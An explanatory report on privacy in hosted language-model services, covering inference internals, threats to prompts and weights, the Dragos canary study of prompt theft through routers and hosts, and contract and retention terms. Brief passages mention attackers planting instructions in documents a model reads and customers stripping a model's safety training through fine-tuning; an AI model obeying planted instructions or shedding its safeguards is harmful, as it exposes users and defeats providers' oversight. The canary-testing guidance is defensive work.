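# Privacy of cloud-hosted language models: protecting users' prompts and providers' weights

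## How a hosted language model works and what each side wants to keep secret

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Most people and companies use one as a cloud service. They send text over the internet to the company that offers the model, called the provider, and the provider's machines return an answer. Some providers rent those machines from another company, called the host, instead of owning them.

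The machines that run a hosted model hold secrets belonging to both the user and the provider. The user's secret is the prompt, which is everything the user sends to the model, including attached files and earlier turns of the conversation. It may contain a patient's history or the source code of an unreleased product. The provider's secret is the weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the model's code can run the model.

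*Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between users, who have to upload prompts that may contain personal information, and the provider, who is unwilling to hand over the model. Installing the model on the user's premises would keep the prompt private but give away the weights. Keeping it in the provider's data centre protects the weights but exposes the prompt.

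### One request, step by step

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the model's weights and dimensions in July 2026. Suppose a provider offers it as a service and a user types a question.

The user's device encrypts the prompt with TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary web pages, so someone who taps the line sees scrambled data. TLS protects the prompt only until it reaches a server run by the provider or by a router, a company that forwards requests to one of many hosts. This server, the gateway, decrypts the prompt. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted model into five layers and places the gateway in the third. The gateway authenticates the caller, enforces rate limits, bills by usage, and checks the prompt against content policies, a step that requires readable text.

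Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text, so this step doesn't keep the text secret. Each token's number selects a row in a large table. That row, called the token's embedding, is 7,168 numbers long in K3.

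The embeddings pass through 93 layers, and each layer does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's numbers the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far and mixes their values according to how well the keys match:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into positive shares that add up to one. The second operation is a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Moonshot split K3's feed-forward networks into 896 "experts" and runs only 16 for each token, so each step uses about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. The lists of numbers passed from layer to layer are called hidden states, and they carry the text's content even though they do not look like text.

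Inference, or running a trained model on a prompt, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values in the key-value cache. In the second, decoding, the server produces the answer one token at a time, reading the cache and adding to it. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole conversation for every new token. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, put the cache's size at tens of gigabytes per session for long documents and long conversations. K3 needs a smaller cache than most models of its size because 69 of its layers keep a fixed-size summary and only 24 keep keys and values for every token.

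The cache, which is derived from the prompt, can also remain on the provider's machines after the user has the answer. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, reuses stored results when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that the software keeps K3's state at the end of each prompt because the next turn of a conversation usually starts by repeating the previous one. The software can also fetch stored results from a separate system outside the GPUs, the graphics processors that do the arithmetic. Noor and colleagues warn that one customer's prompt may leak to another if they share a cache.

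After the last layer, the model computes logits, one score for each of the 160,000 possible next tokens. The server converts these scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the decoding step until the answer is complete. It then turns the tokens back into text, encrypts the text with TLS and sends it to the user. The server may also log the prompt and the answer for debugging or to detect abuse, although billing requires only the token counts.

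### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

Providers commonly encrypt data in transit with TLS and at rest with disk encryption. Neither protects data during computation, because a processor needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply an embedding by a matrix of weights. While the model runs, the prompt is therefore unencrypted in the gateway's memory as text, and in the GPUs' memory as embeddings, hidden states and cache.

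The weights are exposed in the same way as the prompts. A provider can encrypt the weights on disk, but the GPUs need them decrypted, and as Noor and colleagues point out, every decoding step loads them from memory again. Anyone with full control of an ordinary server can in principle copy both the prompts and the weights. Even if a service encrypts everything in transit and at rest, its operator can still read every prompt.

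### What the weights are worth

The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes about 1.6 terabytes (TB) at one byte each, according to 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the cost of running such models. K3 uses half a byte for most of its weights, so the same calculation gives 1.4 TB. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1,560.94 gigabytes, so a product of this value fits on a single 2 TB disk.

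Providers have three reasons to guard the weights. One is the cost of training, since the weights are the main product of a training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Part of that money pays for answering customers' requests, so the quarterly figure is an upper bound on spending on training computation.

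The second reason is competition. A company that obtains the weights can quickly start selling the same service without paying for the training. Hyperstack, which had no part in creating Moonshot's K3, had the model answering requests eleven minutes after starting its software. Moonshot allowed this by publishing the weights, but a provider whose weights leaked would face the same competition without having agreed to it.

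The third reason to keep weights secret is safety. Many safeguards are in the gateway that screens requests, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Others, such as refusing certain requests, are trained into the model, and further training can remove them. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which customers removed this safety training through a provider's own fine-tuning service, which lets them train a hosted model further on their own data. The provider can at least screen that data or close the account, but it has no such control over someone who holds the weights.

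Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in autumn 2026. It removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data because the weights would become public. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary by the Korean developer community PyTorchKR, reports that the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%.

### Who sees what, and who might attack

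| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the user's own machines | The user alone | The user |
| Ordinary hosting | The provider, and the host if there is one | The provider, and the host if there is one |
| Hosting with technical protection | The user alone, as long as the protection holds | The provider; some methods also shut out the host |

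The last row describes the goal of most research in this field. Zeng and colleagues define it as a computation that hides the prompt from the server and the weights from the user, so that neither side learns more than the answer reveals. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026) adopt a strict standard for the user's privacy, under which only the client can read the prompt and the answer. They judge that protected hardware, processors that encrypt memory and isolate a program from the machine's operator, can meet this standard at scale today. Cryptographic methods require less trust in the hardware but much more computation.

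Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. As an intermediate option, banks, hospitals and governments often negotiate a private deployment, in which the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. The provider then has to protect the weights from the customer's administrators as well as its own.

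The right protection depends on the adversary. An outsider may record encrypted traffic or break into a server. Another customer, whose requests run on the same GPUs, may learn something from how quickly answers arrive. The host controls the physical machines, and the provider's staff may have access to logs and live systems. All four threaten the prompt, and anyone who gains control of the machines also threatens the weights. A malicious customer mainly threatens the provider, because each answer reveals a little about the model. A state can gain the same access as any of these adversaries, through legal orders or its own hackers.

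Zhou and colleagues sort attackers by the access they have. Their scheme also includes content injectors, who plant instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, and supply-chain attackers, who tamper with the training data, model files or software before the provider uses them.

Researchers also distinguish adversaries by whether they follow the agreed protocol. An honest-but-curious adversary follows it but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees. A malicious one may depart from it, for instance by returning false intermediate results designed to make the other side reveal more. Most of the cryptographic work assumes honest-but-curious adversaries because the protocols are more efficient, although Zeng and colleagues call the malicious model more realistic. The honest-but-curious assumption suits an employee who reads logs out of curiosity, but a proof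 that relies on it gives no guarantee against a hacked server, which may depart from the protocol.

### Running an open-weight model oneself

The simplest solution is to use an open-weight model, whose developer has already published the weights. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, without sending prompts to a provider. However, they need suitable hardware and have to accept a somewhat less capable model.

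The largest models need expensive hardware. The vLLM team writes that K3 barely fits on one NVIDIA DGX B300, a machine with eight high-end GPUs, and needs at least 16 GPUs of the slightly older B200 type. Cyfuture Cloud's *Expected NVIDIA B300 GPU Price and Server Cost in 2026* estimates $400,000 to $500,000 or more for an eight-GPU B300 server. That is a vendor's guess at market prices, but the Chinese article gives a similar figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is about 3.76 million yuan, or a little over $500,000, for 16 H200 GPUs. Renting avoids the purchase. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 GPUs for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. But rented machines again have a host, with the same access to memory as before.

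For aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a team at the Belgian research centre imec gave the same 64 programming tasks to self-hosted and commercial models. A model small enough for a single GPU solved about a third of them, while the commercial model Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%. K3, on eight B300 GPUs, solved 86.4%, though the team cautions that the tasks may have been in K3's training data. The eight-GPU machine could serve 16 sessions at once, but a typical task took 38 minutes, roughly eight times as long as with the team's commercial baseline. The team doubts that self-hosting saves money and thinks a better reason for it is having data that cannot leave the building.

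How much capability a self-hoster gives up depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. For an organisation that wants an American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days, with Amazon Ergo. These lags grow between releases. K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

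Three months is probably at the low end of the range. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The gap also varies with the task. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On ProgramBench, where models must rebuild a whole program, it scores 31.5 against 65.0 for a leading commercial model, according to PyTorchKR. Someone choosing between the two routes learns more from a trial on their own work than from any average.

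Self-hosting still leaves some exposure to outsiders. vLLM's launch command for K3 and the sample code on Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, both switch on a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's machine, which the supply-chain attacker could exploit. A careful organisation inspects the code, locks the version and disconnects the machine from the internet.

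## Who can read a prompt on its way to the model

A prompt sent to a hosted model often passes through several companies' computers, and each company can read it. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each intermediary decrypts the prompt to decide where to send it next.

### Listing the parties

Many apps have no model of their own and pay another company, the host, to answer users' prompts. Most users know only about the app. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Notion, a note-taking program with an AI assistant, used Fireworks AI as a host, and that a breach at Fireworks exposed some Notion users' chats.

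There may be other companies between the app and the host. Some organisations install gateway software such as LiteLLM, which passes requests from their apps to model providers. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack that compromised one of these gateways. Other apps use a router such as OpenRouter or Vercel, which usually picks the cheapest host. A router may in turn buy from a marketplace, where the seller with the lowest price gets the request. Aggregators, which resell access to many models, can also keep copies. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the aggregator 302.ai left 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, in a storage area open to the internet. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor found the files.

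The host can also forward a request to the model's developer instead of running the model itself. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the host Novita admitted in November 2026 that a routing fault had sent some requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax that should not have gone there.

| Party | What it does with the prompt | Where a customer can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| App | Collects the text, earlier turns and files | The user already knows it |
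| Trackers on the app's web page | Record activity on the page, sometimes including text | The browser's log of network requests |
| Gateway software | Passes requests from apps to providers | The organisation's own IT department |
| Router or aggregator | Chooses a host and forwards the prompt | The app's list of subcontractors |
| Marketplace seller | Resells access to a model | Often nowhere |
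| Host | Runs the model | The app's list of subcontractors or the router's settings |
| Model developer | Runs the model if the host forwards the request | The host's privacy notice, if it mentions forwarding |

Every party in the table may also have logs, backups and staff who can open them. A customer should ask each one what it records, how long it keeps the records and which employees can read them. The answers cover only the companies the customer has been told about, so the customer also needs a way to test where prompts go.

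### Trackers in the browser

A prompt can leak before it reaches the app's servers. Many web pages load trackers, scripts from advertising or analytics companies that can read much of what the page displays. Chat services often generate a title for each conversation from its first prompt. If the service puts this title in the page's title or address, an analytics script may automatically send it to the analytics company. A title like "Side effects of lithium" reveals a good deal even without the rest of the conversation.

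No protection applied after the prompt leaves the browser can undo this kind of leak, because the tracker reads the text there. A user can block trackers, and a company can avoid them by sending requests from its own software through the provider's programming interface (API), which involves no web page.

### The Dragos study

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) tested what happens to prompts after they leave the user. From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. A canary is a unique fake secret planted in one place, so any use of it shows that a person or program has read what was there.

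Dragos's canaries included web links, server passwords, references to private code repositories and access keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS). Dragos put each secret in a single prompt to a single provider. The AWS keys were real but belonged to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could trace each attempt back to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

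The team also mapped the routes that prompts took. It included a link to an image on its own server, and each system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. It then sent slightly malformed requests. When one fails, each router wraps the next system's error message in its own, so the final message shows the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

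The most serious discovery was that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosts. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because these passed through the same systems.

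In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies points out that the host may apply its retention settings only after that point, in which case they could not have protected the prompts. This argument depends on Dragos's interpretation of the pattern, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

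In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the provider won't store prompts and answers after processing the request. ZDR only limits what an honest host keeps, so an intruder can still copy a prompt while the host is processing it.

The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. They looked for stored files and further passwords, and tried to create their own user accounts to keep access. Keys from two of the hosts were used on a single rented server, which suggests that the same attacker had broken into both. Faisal describes a key that Dragos planted on 21 October, which someone used the next day and was still using three weeks later.

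Some prompts leaked without any break-in. Sellers on a marketplace offered models at the lowest prices, switched on ordinary request logging and read what came through. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. The same person also tested an AWS key, which had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded traffic there without its customers' knowledge. The router's operator has told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

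Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports a separate test in which researchers tried 28 cheap paid routers, bought from online shops such as Taobao, and 400 free ones. Seventeen, about 4% of the total, accessed the researchers' AWS canaries. Nine injected malicious code, so a bad router can tamper with traffic as well as read it.

The third group of leaks involved a Chinese AI lab. Its systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The flags evidently didn't stop the fetching, but the higher share doesn't show that they made it more likely, since the flagged prompts may have taken different routes. Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models triggered the same system, so choosing an American host didn't reliably keep a prompt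 away from the lab.

Dragos didn't name the lab in its report, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that the links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the prompts went out. Those delays were long for an automatic check.

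Two other observations are harder to explain as routine link-checking. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that the link-fetching ended on 22 October and that someone then tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. Dragos saw these attempts only for MiniMax's models. In the second case, a secret link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

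### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, which had carried some of the test traffic, replied on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company said it had dropped three hosts and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's offer of one model), some as a precaution rather than because of a proven violation. OpenRouter plans to run similar canary tests continuously and to check whether hosts forward requests to others. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

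OpenRouter has not named the hosts it dropped, and Dragos has not named the three that attackers breached. The two groups may not be the same companies. Customers therefore depend on the notices they receive and on the hosts that have come forward. Those hosts are Novita, Together AI and Phala, which reported an attack on one of its servers.

Together's leak came from samples of customers' prompts that the company had collected for software testing and stored in a private online repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes how one of Together's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code. An automatic scan caught the mistake, but an intruder had already downloaded the samples.

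The samples came from requests to three models, mainly on four days between 24 June and 14 July. The intruder searched them for passwords and keys and tested the ones that turned up, including five of Dragos's canaries. Together says it understands that the intruder's copies have been deleted and has no reason to believe they spread further. It is still reviewing whether the samples contained real credentials or sensitive personal data.

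Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts, started checking all proposed code changes for credentials, and moved towards credentials that expire quickly or give access to less. The new default addresses the cause of this breach, because the intruder could only take what Together had kept. It would have done little against the October breach, in which the attacker apparently copied requests as they came in.

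MiniMax gave its explanation in a notice on 24 November, which the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted web links from forwarded requests, stored them in a log and automatically opened some of them, including links from zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. MiniMax says it recorded only links and IP addresses and found no sign that other content had reached third parties. It has deleted the links and switched the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

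This would account for most of the automatic fetching and may explain part of the Feishu incident. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted the whole link must have had a stored copy. A log of links like the one MiniMax describes would have been enough, though The Hacker News infers that the full prompt was stored. An employee looking into Dragos's complaint could have found the link in that log and shared it with colleagues. This is a guess, because MiniMax hasn't commented on the Feishu chat or on the attempts to download code.

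Even by MiniMax's own account, its system kept part of prompts that customers had marked for zero retention. A private link can itself be a secret, for example if anyone who has it can open a shared document. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resells MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three of the models to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed.

### What the study cannot show

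The published results don't give a leak rate for AI services in general. Dragos has not published how the two million prompts were divided among services, and a few routes could account for most of the leaks. The results also don't include a rate for customers who contract directly with a large provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Moore recommends buying directly from the company that runs the model because fewer parties then see the prompt. This argument is sound, but it isn't based on a measured leak rate.

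One large American provider was also still visiting a secret link more than two months after receiving it in a single request to its search service. The first visit may have been legitimate, since search services open web pages, but the later visits show that the provider had kept the link.

A canary also detects only the use of a secret. If a thief copies prompts to read a company's plans and never tries the passwords, the researchers don't find out, so the three breaches are a minimum. But a visit to a link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt, because security scanners open links automatically. An attempt to log in with a planted password is much stronger evidence.

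### Testing a route with canaries

A customer can repeat the method on a small scale, ideally before sending anything sensitive. The aim is to trace any alarm to one request on one route.

1. List the routes in use. A route is a combination of app, router, host, model and privacy setting. If the router allows it, fix the host, because otherwise two identical requests may go to different companies. OpenRouter's API, for instance, has one setting that restricts a request to ZDR endpoints and another that excludes hosts that may store data.
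2. Create a separate secret for every request. A web link with a long random ending on the customer's own server is the simplest. An AWS key gives better evidence, but it should belong to an empty account with no permissions and full logging, since Dragos's thieves tried to switch on paid AI models. The newsletter tl;dr sec mentions a free tool from the company Tracebit that plants canary AWS keys in software build systems, where they serve the same purpose.
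3. Use one secret of each kind deliberately to check that the alarm works. Keep a few others in the same file as the rest and never send them. If one of those goes off, the leak is in the customer's own systems.
4. Put each secret in a realistic prompt, such as a configuration file with a question about an error. Turn off web browsing and don't ask the model to open the link, or the service will have a legitimate reason to visit it.
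5. Send each secret once and record the time, route and settings. Send some requests with the privacy setting and some without it, to see whether it changes anything.
6. Spread the requests over weeks and watch for at least three months. In Dragos's tests the first sign came anywhere from a few hours to several weeks after the request.
7. If a secret is used, replace every real password and key that has travelled on that route. When reporting it, give the provider only the first few characters. Dragos did this, and it was how the Feishu chat became evidence that someone had kept a copy.

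An alarm shows that someone on the route read the prompt, but not which company is responsible. To narrow it down, the customer can change one part of the route at a time. If secrets sent through two different routers leak whenever the host is the same, the problem is probably at the host or beyond it. If secrets sent through one router leak whichever host is used, the router is the more likely source.

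Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose that someone on the route tries a fraction p of all the secrets that pass through. If each secret has the same independent chance of being tried, the chance that n canaries all stay silent is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 300 canaries and p = 1%, this probability is about 5%. A customer who sends 300 and sees no alarm can therefore be fairly confident that p is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n canaries raise no alarm, p is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence.

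This calculation has two weaknesses. The secrets may not be independent, because attackers can work in bursts. In the October breach, 300 canaries sent on a quiet afternoon would have missed the theft. Also, p measures the share of secrets that someone tries, which may be far lower than the share they read. If a thief copies every prompt but tries only one secret in a thousand, 300 canaries will miss the theft about 74% of the time.

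Careful thieves can also recognise and avoid AWS keys from well-known canary services, because each key contains information about the account it belongs to. A company that only stores prompts, or trains a model on them, may never use the links or keys in them. If no canary is triggered, that is decent evidence that nobody was hunting for passwords on that route during the test, but it can't show that the prompts went unread or that the provider deleted them.

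## What contracts and retention settings promise

Customers can't use canaries to check whether a provider deletes their data or trains on it, so they depend on a contract. Individuals accept the provider's consumer terms when they open an account. Businesses get separate commercial terms, usually with a data processing addendum (DPA) that governs personal data. The promises differ between the two, and some also depend on which model the customer uses.

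### Training on prompts

Training is the hardest use of a prompt to undo, because a provider can delete a log but can't easily remove what a model has learned from the prompt.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to train on users' chats unless they opt out in their settings. Even then, Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user gives feedback on it or the company flags it for safety review. Someone who has opted out can therefore make a whole conversation available for training by clicking the thumbs-up button under one answer.

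Providers usually don't train on business customers' data by default. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business has to turn on Development Partner Mode before Anthropic may train on its data. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between enterprise and personal accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Terms.Law, a site that compares AI companies' terms, also interprets OpenAI's terms as excluding API data from training. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API instead distinguished between paid and unpaid use.

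| Service | Training on prompts by default | How the customer can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans (terms of October 2025) | Yes | Opt out, with exceptions for feedback and safety flags |
| Anthropic, business and API (November 2026) | No | Opt in |
| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT (September 2026) | Yes | Opt out |
| OpenAI, enterprise (September 2026) | No | Opt in |
| Google, Gemini API (2025) | Yes on the free tier, no on the paid tier | Move to the paid tier |

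A promise not to train on "customer data" may allow training on data derived from it. A public dispute over this arose in September 2026.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had worked for almost a year on equations that describe fluid flow. They used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. On 8 September, OpenAI published its own solution to a closely related problem. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of his exchange with OpenAI. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, so Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer.

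OpenAI denies using the pair's work. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it wrote that neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the work before its public release, that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem, and that the two sides' proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

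A day later, OpenAI issued a stronger denial, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company said it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier drafts, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the statement.

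The type of account determines whether training on the drafts would have broken a promise. OpenAI can train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out. A customer who wants to protect ideas should also ask whether a promise not to train covers de-identified data, because a draft proof is just as useful without its author's name.

### Retention and the exceptions to ZDR

How long a provider keeps a user's chats can depend on whether the user allows training on them. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps consumer chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training but doesn't undo training that has already happened.

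Many businesses negotiate zero data retention (ZDR) instead. A company may ignore this promise, as in the Dragos study, and the promise itself may have gaps. A customer should check which models and features it covers and whether the provider can change it later.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days on its "Covered Models", those it considers capable enough to create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six in November 2026, all versions of Fable or Mythos. Under the company's service terms, this rule overrides any earlier zero data retention (ZDR) commitment. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* called the change "a huge adjustment for enterprises". Customers with ZDR could keep it on older Claude models, so a company's ZDR agreement with Anthropic may cover only some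 of the models it uses.

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. The company adds in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that criminals have used credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that it can hardly detect this without monitoring traffic. It denies that it wanted the data for training, and says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

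Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic then announced a system that will let them keep the retained data in their own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use ZDR with the Fable models for internal applications, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement. OpenAI kept ZDR while testing automated safety checks that work alongside it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

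Some large companies reportedly reduced their use of Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarises an article based on people familiar with the matter:

- Nvidia limits Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relies on its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many government clients, has barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.
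- Palantir, which sells data analysis software, has pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable ZDR guarantee before it offers the models through that software.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the three companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. The report doesn't show that Anthropic misused anyone's data, but Palantir's demand addresses a real weakness in the contract, since Anthropic had already overridden one set of ZDR commitments and reserves the right to withdraw the temporary replacement. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, sees the same unresolved question here as in the Buckmaster dispute, which is whether a provider's promise not to look at customers' data is enough or customers need proof that it can't.

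A provider can also meet a sector's privacy rules without offering ZDR. Anthropic lets American healthcare customers use Covered Models with 30-day retention in certain set-ups, under the agreement that US law requires when an outside company handles patient data.

### Human review

Providers usually check stored prompts automatically and allow employees to read some of them. The contract or its supporting pages should explain what triggers human review and who may do it.

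By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations that the company retains under the Covered Models rule, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. The company records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible organisations can get their own access logs, which let someone outside Anthropic notice unexpected access. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations for more than 30 days.

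Employers can sometimes read chats too. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, if someone signs up with a work email address, the company may link the account to the employer's, and the employer's administrator may then see the chats. An employee who wants to ask about a medical problem would be better off using a private account.

### Subcontractors, location, breach notice and audits

Anthropic's September 2025 *Data Processing Addendum* requires the company to give reasonable notice before a new subcontractor gets access to customers' personal data. The customer may object on reasonable privacy or security grounds. Anthropic must impose similar data protection duties on each subcontractor and remains liable for the subcontractor's failures, up to the contract's general limit on liability. These terms protect customers considerably better than sending prompts through an unknown chain of resellers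 would, but they depend on the provider knowing its own chain of subcontractors.

Where prompts are processed can depend on which product a customer buys. Retained prompts stay in Amazon's cloud if the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles them if the customer buys "Claude Platform on AWS". Choosing a European data centre doesn't necessarily prevent American authorities from obtaining the data, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows them to demand data that providers under American jurisdiction store abroad.

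A breach-notice clause should set a deadline in hours or days and state when that period starts. It usually starts when the provider learns of the breach, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have helped customers of the three breached hosts until Dragos raised the alarm.

Audit rights let the customer check the provider's conduct, but large providers often supply an outside auditor's report instead of letting each customer inspect their systems. The customer should check whether that report covers prompt logs, backups and staff access as well as the company's general security.

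### When the law overrides a promise to delete

Almost every deletion promise has an exception for legal obligations. The best-known example is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which the newspaper accuses OpenAI of training on its articles without permission. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones deleted by users who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI fought the order and has since restored users' control over deletion, according to its own partisan account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

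The newspaper also wanted to search the chats for copies of its articles and for attempts to get around its paywall. OpenAI says the original demand was for 1.4 billion conversations, while The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) gives 120 million. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million but later objected to handing over all of it, arguing that 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to the case. It proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations.

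Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang reasoned OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, because it would remove identifying details and a protective order restricted use of the data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026 and also rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI has complied.

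The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so some chats were about three years old when OpenAI handed them over. It did not include business, education or API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The court dismissed some of the newspaper's claims in August 2026, and the parties were still fighting over evidence in October.

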